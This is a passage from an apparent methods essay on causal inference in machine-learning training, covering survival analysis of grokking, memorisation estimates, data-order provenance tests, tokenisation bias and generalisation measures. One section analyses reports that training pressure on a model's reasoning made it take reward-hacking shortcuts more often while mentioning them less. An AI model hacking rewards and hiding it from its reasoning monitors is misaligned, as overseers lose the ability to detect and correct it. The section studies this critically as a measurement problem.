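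A researcher who cannot justify assuming a constant hazard ratio can compare survival curves, or the restricted mean survival time (RMST) up to a stated horizon. Both describe all the runs that started, so they preserve the benefit of random assignment.

### Immortal time and landmarks

Suppose the hazard is constant and runs take 20,000 epochs on average to generalise. At epoch 10,000 a researcher resets the optimiser in a random half of the runs that have not yet generalised, and the reset has no effect. The reset runs generalise after 30,000 epochs on average. All the other runs, including those that generalised before epoch 10,000, average about 15,600. The reset seems to cause a long delay because only runs that had already gone 10,000 epochs without generalising could receive it. Epidemiologists call this waiting period immortal time, because patients in a medical study must survive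 it to be treated.

The same error arises when researchers compare runs in which an internal feature eventually appeared with runs in which it did not, because runs that learn late have more time for the feature to appear.

Landmark analysis fixes a time in advance, here epoch 10,000, and keeps only the runs that have not had the event by then. It groups these runs by what has happened up to the landmark and compares what happens afterwards. In this example, every run in both groups went 10,000 epochs without the event, and both groups average 30,000 epochs, which correctly shows no effect.

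A landmark solves only the problem of timing. Its results apply only to runs that have not yet learned by the landmark, and they don't account for later changes. If the proposed cause was not assigned at random, confounding remains. If an earlier treatment affected which runs reached the landmark without learning, analyzing only those runs can create a new association between the treatment and the seed. An early landmark reduces this risk but may come before the feature of interest has developed.

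*Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) has a similar design. It uses measurements at epoch 1,000, including the weight norm, weight decay and accuracy on unseen examples, to predict whether a network will generalise and keep that ability, generalise and then lose it, or never generalise. A simple classifier trained on 998 runs scored 0.678 on 50 new ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The study calls its predictors correlational. Weight decay was the most useful predictor in a second classifier, and it may well influence the others.

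Preceding grokking is also weak evidence of causing it, because anything that reliably happens early in training will precede grokking in every run. *Thermodynamic Weight Decay* (2026) reports that a statistic of a network's attention peaked before grokking in all ten seeds, by 2,400 epochs on average. Yet the time of the peak had almost no correlation with the time of grokking (−0.10). If the peak started a process that took a fairly constant time to finish, later peaks should have gone with later grokking. Ten seeds are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but they give no support for using the time of the peak to predict when a network will grok.

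### Mediation when the outcome is a time

Researchers studying what mediates the time to an event need to measure the mediator before the event. Truong measured logit scale at the moment each network generalised, and Hampton and colleagues measured embeddings at epoch 50,000. Neither measurement met this requirement. Measuring at a fixed later epoch has the same problem if some runs have already generalised by then, because in those runs the mediator's value can be a consequence of generalising.

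The first formal methods, which Li and Wei (2026), in *SurroPilot*, trace to work by VanderWeele in 2011, defined direct and indirect effects in terms of hazards. Such effects inherit the difficulty that later hazards concern only the subjects still waiting. Beclin and Vo (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Causal Meta-Mediation Analysis with Survival Outcomes*, use the probability that the event has not happened by a chosen time ν. If T(a, m) is the event time under treatment a and mediator value m, the natural indirect effect is

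P{T(a, M(1)) > ν} − P{T(a, M(0)) > ν}.

As an example from network training, let the treatment be weight decay and the mediator be whether the weight norm is low at epoch 1,000. Suppose the norm is low in 80% of runs with weight decay and 30% of runs without it, and that the following shares of runs have not yet learned at epoch 20,000.

| | Low norm at epoch 1,000 | High norm at epoch 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
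| With weight decay | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Without weight decay | 0.3 | 0.9 |

With weight decay, the share of runs that have not yet learned is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.28. If weight decay did not change the norm, the share would be 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.48, so the indirect effect is 0.28 − 0.48 = −0.20. Without weight decay, the share is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.72, so the direct effect is 0.48 − 0.72 = −0.24 and the total effect is 0.28 − 0.72 = −0.44.

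These figures can be interpreted causally only under assumptions like sequential ignorability, which differences in the initial weights could easily violate. Censoring must also be independent of the event time among runs with the same treatment, mediator and measured characteristics. Beclin and Vo add that the mediator must be measured shortly after treatment begins, before any event can occur. Measuring it early also leaves less time for weight decay to create new confounders.

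Measuring the norm only at epoch 1,000 can miss part of its role as a mediator, because the norm keeps changing afterward. Any effect of weight decay through the later norm counts as direct unless it follows from the early norm, so a small indirect effect would not show that the norm is unimportant. Clamping the norm throughout training avoids this problem but changes the estimand.

### When finished models fail

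Survival analysis can also describe how long a finished model works before it fails. Ord (2025), in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, examined data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of the tasks AI agents can complete. It expresses length as the time a skilled person would need. Ord suggested that an agent's hazard of failing is roughly constant for each minute of this human time. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

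S(t) = 2^(−t/H),

where H is the half-life, the length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent would succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as H, and 99% of the time only on tasks about 1/69 as long. One possible explanation is that a long task is a chain of steps, and a mistake at any step ruins the whole.

The data do not show this process directly. They record whether an agent completed a task, not the moment at which it went wrong, and the points on the curve at different lengths come from different tasks. Mixing tasks can change the shape of a hazard completely. Suppose that half of all tasks have a constant hazard of 0.1 per hour and the other half 0.5. The average hazard among attempts that have not yet failed is

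h(t) = (0.1e^(−0.1t) + 0.5e^(−0.5t)) / (e^(−0.1t) + e^(−0.5t)).

| Hour | Attempts that have not failed | Share of these on the harder tasks | Average hazard per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 0.30 |
| 1 | 76% | 40% | 0.26 |
| 2 | 59% | 31% | 0.22 |
| 5 | 34% | 12% | 0.15 |
| 10 | 19% | 2% | 0.11 |

The overall hazard halves in five hours because the harder tasks drop out, even though no agent becomes more reliable as it works. Mixing tasks of different difficulty can also hide a hazard that rises within each task. If easier tasks make up a growing share of those that remain, the overall hazard can look constant. A constant hazard is therefore compatible with a chain of steps but is not evidence for it, and a falling hazard does not show that agents recover from their mistakes. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to run the same tasks many times and record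 when each attempt first went wrong.

The shape still matters for prediction. In the mixture, agents succeed half the time at about 2.8 hours. A constant hazard with that half-life would predict a success rate of 8% at ten hours instead of 19%. For short tasks, assuming a constant hazard overestimates success instead. A common alternative is the Weibull curve, S(t) = exp(−(t/a)ᵏ), which has a constant hazard if k = 1 and a falling one if k is smaller. With k = 0.6, an agent would reach 99% reliability only on tasks about 1/1,160 as long as its half-life, compared with 1/69 under a constant hazard. Two curves that match for tasks of medium length can thus differ greatly for the short tasks on which a user might want to trust an agent completely.

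Survival analysis can also treat conversations as subjects and the turn at which a model first contradicts itself as the event. In *Time-to-Inconsistency*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) fitted Cox and other survival models to conversations in which users challenged a model's answers. Abrupt changes of meaning from one prompt to the next were associated with a higher hazard of failure, while gradual drift accumulated over the conversation was associated with a lower one. Only a conversation that has lasted can accumulate much drift, so using the final total to explain survival from the first turn could make drift look protective through immortal time bias alone. Using only the drift up to each turn avoids that error, but the topic or the user may still influence both the drift and the failure.

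## Natural experiments within a single training run

Survival analysis needs many training runs because each run supplies only one event time, and few organisations can afford to train a large language model many times. But a single run processes millions of pieces of text, each at a particular point in training. At any checkpoint, researchers can compare text that the model has already trained on with text that it has not. The cases are then pieces of text rather than runs, so one run provides both groups. If the split between the groups is close to random, the comparison is a natural experiment.

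### Difference-in-differences

Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) used this idea in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* to measure memorisation, which they define as how much training on a text changes the model's ability to predict it. Many studies instead call a text memorised if the model can complete it word for word from its opening. This assumes that the model could not have done so without training on the text, which is reasonable for a long and unusual passage but not for a short or predictable one.

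Let Y_c(x; g) be the log-likelihood of sequence x at checkpoint c if the model trained on x at step g. This is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole sequence. Let Y_c(x; ∞) be the log-likelihood if the model never trained on x. The estimand is

τ(g, c) = E[Y_c(x; g) − Y_c(x; ∞)],

averaged over the sequences that the run used at step g. The data reveal only the first term, because nobody has a copy of the model that skipped those sequences. The simplest substitute for the second term is the average log-likelihood of held-out sequences at the same checkpoint. This works if the training and held-out sequences are random draws from one collection. It fails if, for example, developers removed duplicates from the training data but not from the held-out data, so that one set is easier to predict.

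Difference-in-differences, a method from economics, compares changes instead of levels. The numbers below are invented.

| Sequences | Log-likelihood just before step g | Log-likelihood at checkpoint c | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on at step g | −5,100 | −5,090 | +10 |
| Held out | −5,120 | −5,114 | +6 |

The held-out sequences gained 6 units because the model learned from other text. The trained sequences gained 10, so the estimated effect of training on them is 10 − 6 = 4. Comparing only the levels at checkpoint c would give 24, but 20 of those units were there before the model had trained on the sequences. With Ȳ for the average over a group, the estimator is

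[Ȳ_c(g) − Ȳ_{g−1}(g)] − [Ȳ_c(∞) − Ȳ_{g−1}(∞)].

An effect of 4 makes a whole sequence about 55 times more probable (e⁴). The models in this study predict 2,048 tokens in each sequence, so each token becomes only about 0.2% more probable on average.

The method rests on two assumptions. *Parallel trends* means that if the network had not trained on the trained sequences, they would have gained as much on average as the held-out ones. This is a weaker requirement than random draws from one collection, because the two groups may start at different levels. An analyst can check whether the groups moved together before step g, but not whether they would have continued to do so. *No anticipation* means that training on a sequence has no effect before the training happens. In economics this can fail because people react to a policy before it takes effect. A network cannot do that, but if it has already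 trained on a copy of the sequence, the starting level will include some memorisation.

Lesci and colleagues applied the method to the eight Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 12 billion weights, using the versions trained on deduplicated data to reduce problems with copies. The public checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so they treated each block of 1,000 steps as a single treatment time. They sampled 100 sequences from each block, plus 2,000 held-out sequences, and followed them through the model's first pass over the data, about 95,000 steps.

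The effect of training on a block, measured just afterwards, was larger early in the run than late, and it roughly followed the learning rate. Each block's effect then faded for about 25,000 steps before levelling off. Larger models memorised more and kept more of it, while the smallest showed no lasting effect. By the end of the pass, many blocks had no statistically significant effect left, and the most recent blocks had the largest effects. The pattern in the 12-billion-weight model could be predicted from the 410-million-weight model, but less well from the two smallest models.

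Lesci and colleagues suggest that a high learning rate makes each sequence leave a stronger trace but also makes later updates more likely to overwrite it. A single run cannot test this explanation, because the learning rate followed a fixed schedule and was the same for every sequence in a given step. The design identifies the effect of training on text at step 50,000, but if that effect differs from the effect at step 10,000, the cause could be the learning rate or what the model had learned by then. Researchers would need runs with different schedules to separate the two.

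### Shuffled data as random assignment

Developers usually shuffle their training data, which randomly assigns each sequence a position in training, even if nobody intended an experiment. Properties of the text therefore cannot confound a comparison between early and late sequences, except by chance.

Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, used the random order of training data to test whether one model derives from another. Suppose Alice has trained a model on shuffled data and suspects that Bob's model is a modified copy. She measures the log-likelihood that Bob's model assigns to each of her training sequences, and correlates it with the order in which her own model was trained on them. If Bob trained his model independently, it cannot depend on Alice's shuffle, so every order is equally likely to give the highest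 correlation. Alice can therefore reshuffle the order many times, without retraining, and count how often the correlation is at least as large as the real one. This gives an exact p-value, whatever the data contain.

The correlations were tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1. They can still be very clear, because the test statistic grows with the square root of the number of sequences n:

t ≈ ρ√n.

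A correlation ρ of 0.01 gives t ≈ 1 with 10,000 sequences, which is indistinguishable from chance, and t ≈ 10 with a million sequences, which would almost never occur by chance. Kuditipudi and colleagues also subtracted the log-likelihood under an unrelated model. This removed much of the variation in how predictable different texts are and cut the number of queries by a factor of ten.

They tested more than 40 models that other people had fine-tuned from Pythia and from OLMo, Ai2's family of open models. The p-value was at most about 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. As a control, they used two Pythia models of the same size that had been trained on the data in independent orders. The order used for one model correlated with that model's log-likelihoods, but hardly at all with the other's.

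The test also revealed an error in the documentation of a widely studied model, the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia. The version documented as trained on deduplicated data had almost certainly been trained on the original data instead (p = 10⁻⁶⁰). An analyst who relied on the documentation would have assigned the wrong treatment times to this model's sequences. Researchers who depend on a recorded data order can first check it with the same test.

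### How the verdict on data order changed

Biderman and colleagues report that the team behind Pythia predicted in 2023 that models would be more likely to memorise text that appeared later in training. The team's first experiments found that order made no difference, but later work by Lesci and colleagues and by Kuditipudi and colleagues, using more refined methods, found that it did. Biderman and colleagues present this as a model of good science because the researchers stated the hypothesis in advance and a null result led them to improve their methods.

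Lesci and colleagues think the conflict arose from differences in how the studies measured memorisation and analysed the data. The size of the correlations makes this plausible. A study that counts only texts reproduced word for word will miss a slight rise in the probability of every recent text, and a study with too few texts will miss it even with a better measure.

In the newer results, early text had a larger effect than late text when each was measured just after the model trained on it, but a smaller effect when both were measured at the end of the pass. Early text must therefore have lost more of its effect in between. Kuditipudi and colleagues' correlation alone could not establish this, because it could also have arisen if late text had left a stronger trace from the start. Work by Duan and colleagues (2024), cited by Biderman and colleagues, further complicates the comparison by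 suggesting that models absorb text most readily between 10% and 20% of the way through training.

Text described as "forgotten" may still leave very small traces in the model. Lesci and colleagues found no significant effect for many early blocks, but they had only 100 sequences per block. Kuditipudi and colleagues could still detect the order of the first pass in an OLMo model that had since trained on another 544 billion tokens, and more faintly in one that had trained on another 2.3 trillion.

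### Regression discontinuity

Some treatments depend on a cutoff instead of a random number. If a university gives scholarships to everyone who scores at least 80 on an exam, students who score 79 and 80 are nearly alike, but only those with 80 get the money. Regression discontinuity compares cases just above and just below the cutoff.

Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, applied the method to tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens. A tokeniser might represent "hello" as one token or as two, "he" and "llo". They asked how much more probability a model assigns to a string if the string has its own token. Comparing all strings that have their own token with all those that do not would be misleading, because tokenisers give tokens to common strings, which a model would predict better anyway.

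Byte-pair encoding, a common method for building a tokeniser, starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. It stops when the vocabulary reaches a size K that the developer chose beforehand, such as 32,000. If researchers let the algorithm continue, they learn which tokens it would have added next. The strings ranked 31,990 and 32,010 have about the same frequency, but only the former has its own token. Let Y be the average log-probability of a string across the contexts in which it appears. The estimand is the size of the jump at the cutoff:

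(limit of E[Y | rank = k] as k approaches K from below) − (the same limit from above).

The identifying assumption is *continuity*, meaning that the average log-probability would change smoothly across rank K if having a token made no difference. It would fail if something else that affects prediction also changed abruptly at K. There are too few strings right at the cutoff for a precise estimate, so Lesci and colleagues fitted a straight line with a jump at the cutoff to strings in a window of 5,000 around it. A wider window provides more data but relies more on the line having the right shape. The estimates were unstable with windows below 500 strings but stable with at least 1,000 on each side, and more flexible curves gave similar estimates.

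In a model with 57 million weights (not counting its embeddings), strings at the cutoff had an estimated log-probability of −7.72 with their own token and −10.60 without one. The difference of 2.88 means that a string was nearly 18 times more probable with its own token (e^2.88). In a model with 850 million weights, the difference was about 1, or a factor of 2.7. It was also smaller with a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens than with one of 32,000 or 128,000.

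Part of the effect exists before any learning. An untrained model gives each of 32,000 tokens about the same probability, so a one-token string has a log-probability of −ln 32,000, or about −10.4, and a two-token string has about −20.7. In the small model, this gap fell sharply in the first 2,000 steps and then slowly widened again, although a perfect model would give the string the same probability whether it was one token or two. Lesci and colleagues do not have a full explanation for this pattern.

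They had to train new models because developers rarely publish which tokens would have come after the cutoff. They still avoided the thousands of runs it would have taken to train separate models with and without each token.

### Interference between examples

All three designs handle pieces of text as separate cases, but the same weights process all of them, so training on any sequence changes the model's predictions for others. Statisticians call this interference, and it violates the usual assumption that treating one case does not affect the others.

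Most interference does not bias difference-in-differences. In the example, the held-out sequences gained 6 units entirely from training on other text, and the method is designed to subtract such gains. Bias arises when the held-out sequences benefit specifically from training on the treated ones. Suppose 1 of those 6 units came from step g itself, because its text shared many phrases with the held-out text. Without step g, the held-out sequences would have gained only 5 units, and under parallel trends so would the trained ones. The true effect of the step on its own text is then 10 − 5 = 5, but the method still gives 10 − 6 = 4.

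One step contributes little to a run of 95,000, so this error is probably small on average, but it could be large for text that exists in many slightly different copies. Biderman and colleagues note that when a model seems to have memorised a text after a single exposure, it has often reconstructed the text from a template. A held-out group with the same share of templated text helps, because the model will also get better at predicting the held-out templated text. The estimate then excludes what the model could have learned from the template elsewhere.

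Interference does not undermine the p-values of Kuditipudi and colleagues, because their null hypothesis is that Bob's model does not depend on Alice's shuffle, directly or indirectly. But once the test has rejected that hypothesis, the correlation does not isolate the effect of moving one sequence to a later position. It also reflects how later sequences weakened the traces of earlier ones, which is a form of interference. Kuditipudi and colleagues compare the model to a palimpsest, a parchment on which old writing remains faintly visible under the new.

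The estimand in the tokenisation study is the effect of adding one token while the rest of the vocabulary stays the same. Once "hello" has its own token, the separate token "llo" appears less often in the training data, which could make other words that contain it harder to predict. This hardly matters for one token in 32,000. It matters more if developers take a positive effect as a sign that a larger vocabulary could improve the model's predictions, as Lesci and colleagues propose, because adding thousands of tokens would change how much of the training data is split into tokens. The jump at the cutoff measures the gain for strings that get a token, but not any losses for the others.

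### From one run to others

The memorisation study measures what happened in particular models. Earlier researchers trained many models with and without a given example and averaged the results, so their estimates describe an architecture and training procedure. Lesci and colleagues point out that this averaging removes the effect of when the example appeared in training. But their own confidence intervals account only for the choice of sequences and not for a different seed, so they understate the uncertainty about what another run would do. The results are similar across Pythia models of different sizes, which is some reassurance, but those models trained on the same data, which may explain part of the similarity.

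The direction of the order effect has broader support. Kuditipudi and colleagues found it in Pythia, in several generations of OLMo, and in small models that they trained on children's stories. It is less certain that memorisation fades at the same rate in other models, since the rate may depend on Pythia's learning rate schedule. The tokenisation effect had the same sign in every model tested, but its magnitude varied almost threefold across model sizes. All those models learned mainly from English text. The estimates apply strictly only to strings near the cutoff, although the fitted lines were nearly flat on either side of it.

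Researchers can test how much the outcome depends on the order of the data at the end of training without repeating whole runs. Kuditipudi and colleagues reshuffled the last few per cent of the data for their small models and trained on it again from an earlier checkpoint. They also used published OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, each of which has three versions that trained on the same final 50 billion tokens, about 1% of training, in different orders.

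A training run can serve as its own comparison only for treatments that differ between pieces of text. Every sequence in a run shares the same model size, optimiser and weight decay, so comparing sequences within the run cannot show what a different weight decay would have done.

### Training pressure on a model's reasoning

A case from Google shows what happens when a change affects a whole run. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. If training penalises reasoning that mentions such shortcuts, the model may learn to stop mentioning them while still taking them.

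Google analysed a small existing training run to estimate what happens when training acts directly on a model's reasoning, according to a passage from its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was not part of any production model. Over the run, features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, while hacking-related terms became 61% less common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

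These three figures compare the run only with its own beginning, so they cannot separate the effect of pressure on the reasoning from the effects of everything else that changed during training. Models often get better at finding shortcuts as they train, and their reasoning may become shorter for unrelated reasons. Google therefore also looked at a comparable run after hiding the reasoning, presumably from whatever scored the model. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run but fell by 61% in the first, so together the two runs form a rough difference-in-differences.

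The model mentioned hacking much less under the pressure, as one would expect if training discouraged such language. This is fairly good evidence that the pressure caused the drop. But there was only one run with the pressure and one without, and nobody assigned the pressure at random. Any difference between the runs in tasks, starting model or scoring could account for some of the gap.

The comparison in the passage that Cheng quotes covers only mentions of hacking, and the rise in unmentioned hacks needs a separate comparison. An example that starts with 100 hacks shows why. It assumes that their number rose by 26%, in line with the features of the solutions. The last row is an invented run in which hacking rises just as much but the number of mentioned hacks does not change.

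| | All hacks | Mentioned | Not mentioned | Share not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the affected run | 100 | 88.8 | 11.2 | 11.2% |
| End of the affected run | 126 | 80.1 | 45.9 | 36.4% |
| End of an invented run with constant mentions | 126 | 88.8 | 37.2 | 29.5% |

Most of the increase in the share could thus occur without any fall in the number of mentioned hacks. To attribute the whole increase to the pressure on the reasoning, one would need to know how common hacking was in the comparison run and how much of it went unmentioned. The table also shows that the number of mentioned hacks fell by only about 10%, while hacking-related terms fell by 61%, so the 61% is not the proportion of mentioned hacks that disappeared. The model may have used fewer such terms each time it mentioned a hack, or the two measures may have covered different answers.

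A comparison within the affected run would not have solved these problems. If training had acted on the reasoning in only half of the tasks, chosen at random, a habit of not mentioning shortcuts could still have spread to the other half, because the model uses the same weights for all its tasks. The difference between the halves would then understate the effect. With this much interference, the comparison has to come from a separate run.

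Even separate runs may not be independent. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a post about accidental training of this kind at another developer, warns that companies may use an affected model to help train the reasoning of later models, and that these could inherit some of its concealment. A later run is a clean comparison only if neither its starting model nor its training data came from an affected model.

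## Planned sweeps in which the proposed cause is only observed

Researchers need separate runs to study a setting that every example in a run shares, such as weight decay or model size. In a planned sweep, they choose several values of one or more hyperparameters and train networks at each combination, usually with several seeds. They also record internal quantities that might explain the outcome. Many studies then treat a correlation between such a quantity and the outcome as evidence of a mechanism.

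A sweep identifies the total effect of each hyperparameter on the outcome and on every quantity the researchers record. The experimenter fixes the settings before each run, so nothing about the run can influence them, and assigning them at random would add little. But a hyperparameter can also confound the relationship between a recorded quantity and the outcome, so the sweep does not identify the mechanism by which the hyperparameter affects the outcome.

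### How a regression credits the wrong variable

Suppose a hyperparameter λ changes two internal quantities, M = 2λ and U = 3λ, and the outcome is Y = U. A researcher records M but has not thought of U.

| λ | M | U | Y | Y with M clamped at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Clamping M does not change Y, but a regression of Y on M makes M seem to carry the entire effect of λ on Y. Across these runs Y = 1.5M exactly, and raising λ by 1 raises M by 2. The product, 2 × 1.5 = 3, equals the whole effect of λ on Y.

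Adding λ to the regression, as Baron and Kenny's method requires, does not help because M and λ are collinear (each is an exact linear function of the other). The equation Y = βλ + γM fits the data perfectly whenever β + 2γ = 3. With β = 3 and γ = 0, none of the effect passes through M. With β = 1 and γ = 1, two thirds of it does, and with β = 0 and γ = 1.5, all of it does. Training at more values of λ cannot show which of these answers is correct.

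The researcher needs some variation in M that does not come from λ, which a second hyperparameter κ could supply. If M = 2λ + κ while U is still 3λ, runs with the same λ but different κ have different M and the same Y, and the regression correctly gives M a coefficient of zero. This works only if κ does not affect Y except through M.

M and U also vary with the seed. Let M = 2λ + e and U = 3λ + f, where e and f are the seed's contributions. If e and f are unrelated, a regression on λ and M again gives M a coefficient of zero, given enough runs. But the same initial weights may raise both M and U. If f = e, then Y = 3λ + e = λ + M, and the regression attributes two thirds of λ's effect to M, even though M still has no effect on Y.

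### Ranking measures of generalisation

The largest studies of this kind concern the generalisation gap, which is a network's error rate on unseen examples minus its error rate on training examples. Theorists have proposed many measures that should increase with the gap. Some are norms of the weights, and others measure sharpness, which is how easily small changes to the weights raise the training error. In 2016 Keskar and colleagues varied the batch size, the number of examples used in each training step, and observed that greater sharpness accompanied worse generalisation.

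Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tested more than 40 measures. They trained 3⁷ = 2,187 image classifiers, one for each combination of seven hyperparameters with three values each, until all reached the same low training error. Repeats and a second dataset brought the total to over 10,000 networks. They considered a more direct test, adding a measure to the training objective to lower it, but saw two problems. The added term could make training harder for unrelated reasons, and ordinary training may already keep the measure low through an effect that experimenters can't disable.

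Jiang and colleagues scored each measure by Kendall's τ, which is based on whether, in each pair of networks, the one with the higher value of the measure also has the larger generalization gap. The score is 1 if this is true of every pair, −1 if it is true of none, and about 0 if the measure and the gap are unrelated. A measure can get a fairly high τ by tracking a single influential hyperparameter. For example, one that perfectly recorded a network's depth and was otherwise random would have had a τ of 0.362. They therefore also calculated τ among networks that differed in only one hyperparameter, and averaged the results over all seven hyperparameters. The depth measure scored only 0.11 on this average, which they called Ψ.

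Ψ prevents the six hyperparameters that are held fixed from confounding a comparison, but the one that varies can still confound it. In the example with λ, M and U, only λ varies, and M would get a perfect score.

To address this, Jiang and colleagues borrowed a conditional-independence test from causal discovery, which tries to infer a causal graph from data. In an algorithm published by Verma and Pearl in 1991, two variables keep a link only if they remain associated whatever other variables one holds fixed. For a pair of networks, let V_μ record which has the higher value of the measure and V_g which has the larger gap. The test asks how much V_μ reveals about V_g once the values of a set S of hyperparameters are known:

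K = the minimum over S of I(V_μ; V_g | S) / H(V_g | S).

H is the uncertainty about which gap is larger, and I is how much the measure reduces that uncertainty. K is zero if the association vanishes for some choice of S.

| Measure | τ | Ψ | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness, with changes scaled to the size of each weight | 0.484 | 0.516 | 0.054 |
| Path norm, which combines weights along routes through the network | 0.373 | 0.311 | 0.024 |
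| Norm of all the weights | 0.073 | 0.052 | 0.004 |
| Measure based on the spectral norm, the most a layer can stretch its input | −0.537 | −0.434 | 0.036 |
| The true gap plus random noise of about 5 percentage points | 0.438 | 0.256 | 0.050 |

Sharpness did best, and by K it was about as informative as a noisy measurement of the gap itself. The spectral measure was strongly associated with the gap, but in the wrong direction, which K does not penalise.

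A positive K is weaker evidence of causation than it appears, because S never contained more than two of the seven hyperparameters. Suppose three hyperparameters each raise both M and U, and Y = U. Whichever two the analyst holds fixed, the third still raises both M and Y, so K stays positive even though M has no effect on Y. Holding all seven fixed was impossible because each combination had only one network, leaving nothing to compare. Jiang and colleagues also assumed that hyperparameters affect generalisation only through some measure, which excludes any unmeasured route. They described their method as a small step towards a causal analysis.

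### Looking for the worst case

A measure can do well on average and still fail completely in some settings. In *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) argued that a theory of generalisation should be judged by its worst result. They varied the learning rate, depth, width, training set size and dataset, and trained each of the 1,000 resulting combinations with ten seeds. They defined an "environment" as a pair of combinations that differ in one setting, such as depth 3 and depth 4. In each environment, they calculated how often a measure wrongly predicted which network had the larger generalisation gap.

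Each of the 24 measures tested made the wrong prediction every time in at least one environment. One measure based on flatness, the opposite of sharpness, did well when depth rose from 3 to 4 but failed completely when it rose from 4 to 5. Almost all its failures when depth changed were on one of the two image datasets. Some measures based on weight norms rose with the size of the training set in certain small networks, although more data generally improves generalisation.

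Changing the width barely altered the gap, so noise often determined which network had the smaller gap. After Dziugaite and colleagues removed the environments with too little reliable difference, only 328 of 4,000 comparisons of width remained. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, they found no measure that on average predicted the effect of depth much better than chance, whereas Jiang and colleagues had found several. The two studies used different ranges of settings, and most of the earlier networks used dropout, which randomly disables units during training, so a measure's score depends on which networks researchers train.

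Robustness is linked to causation because a prediction that holds under every possible intervention must depend on causes. But this sweep changed only settings and data, and Dziugaite and colleagues left interventions on the path of training to future work. In the example, Y = 1.5M holds at every value of λ, so M would pass a test that varied only λ. A measure that fails the test may still have an effect. Suppose extra depth raises sharpness, which widens the generalisation gap by 1, and also changes something else that narrows the gap by 2. Sharpness will then predict the wrong direction every time, even though it does harm generalisation.

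Dziugaite and colleagues also show that a useful predictor need not be a cause. A support vector machine separates two classes with a boundary defined by a list of weights **w**. Training picks the **w** with the smallest norm, or length, that keeps every training example at a required distance from the boundary, measured in units that depend on **w**. A small norm then indicates that the classes are well separated, and the error has a provable bound that depends on the norm. But the norm reflects how the data and the training rule interact, and doubling **w** after training doubles the norm without changing any classification or the error.

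### Sharpness in 2026

Sharpness remains a leading candidate, but researchers no longer expect it to explain generalisation alone. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the finding that many popular measures correlate only weakly with generalisation. It tests sixteen pairs, each combining a measure of sharpness with a measure of complexity. Suitably defined pairs explain much of the variation in generalisation across a range of settings. Their success depends substantially on the size of the weight change used to measure sharpness, and the choice of complexity measure affects how robust the result is.

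Jiang and colleagues had found that dividing a norm by the size of the tolerated change worked no better than using that size alone. The newer result suggests that including complexity helps if both it and the size of the tolerated change are measured well and allowed to vary separately. However, an analyst who can choose among sixteen pairs and several scales is also more likely to find a combination that fits. Cheng and colleagues report that some failures remain, and leave open whether these call for better measurements or more factors.

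"Explain" here means that the pair accounts for variation in the data. Hyperparameters could still change sharpness, complexity and generalisation through separate mechanisms. Showing that sharpness causes poor generalisation would require an experiment that changes sharpness while keeping the hyperparameters' other effects fixed. Clamps are an attempt to do this for the weight norm.

### A mediation analysis of 27 runs

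Bhand and Joshi (2026), in *Multi-Horizon Consistency as Geometry*, fitted a mediation model to a sweep. Their networks learned to predict videos of moving handwritten digits by encoding each frame as a list of numbers and predicting how the list would change. The hyperparameter λ weights an extra objective that rewards predictions up to 20 steps ahead for matching the encodings of the actual frames. The proposed mediator, L, measures how far apart two internal states move over 20 predicted steps. If L is below 1, at least 95% of the sampled pairs end up closer together. The outcome, E, is the error in predicting frames 20 steps ahead.

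| λ | Runs | L (mean ± standard deviation) | E (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4.96 ± 2.01 | 0.365 ± 0.0007 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 1.04 ± 0.03 | 0.177 ± 0.0003 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 1.06 ± 0.03 | 0.177 ± 0.0001 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 1.04 ± 0.04 | 0.177 ± 0.0002 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 1.01 ± 0.06 | 0.177 ± 0.0003 |
| 1.0 | 3 | 1.06 ± 0.06 | 0.177 ± 0.0003 |
| 1.2 | 3 | 1.12 ± 0.04 | 0.177 ± 0.0004 |

Bhand and Joshi applied Baron and Kenny's regressions to the logarithms of L and E, and estimated that L mediates 94% of λ's association with E (95% interval 88% to 100%). The estimate fell to about 80% (65% to 95%) when the 27 runs were entered separately instead of as seven averages. They call the result associational because they did not randomise λ, and warn readers not to conclude that raising λ reduces E by reducing L.

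That caution is right for the claim that λ reduces prediction error through L, but unnecessary for the total effect of λ. Bhand and Joshi chose the values of λ themselves and repeated seeds across them, so no property of a run could have influenced its λ. Raising λ from 0 to 0.8 therefore caused both the reduction in L and the rough halving of prediction error in this set-up. Bhand and Joshi suggest randomising λ as the next step towards a causal claim about the route through L, but this would not help much, because they would still only observe L.

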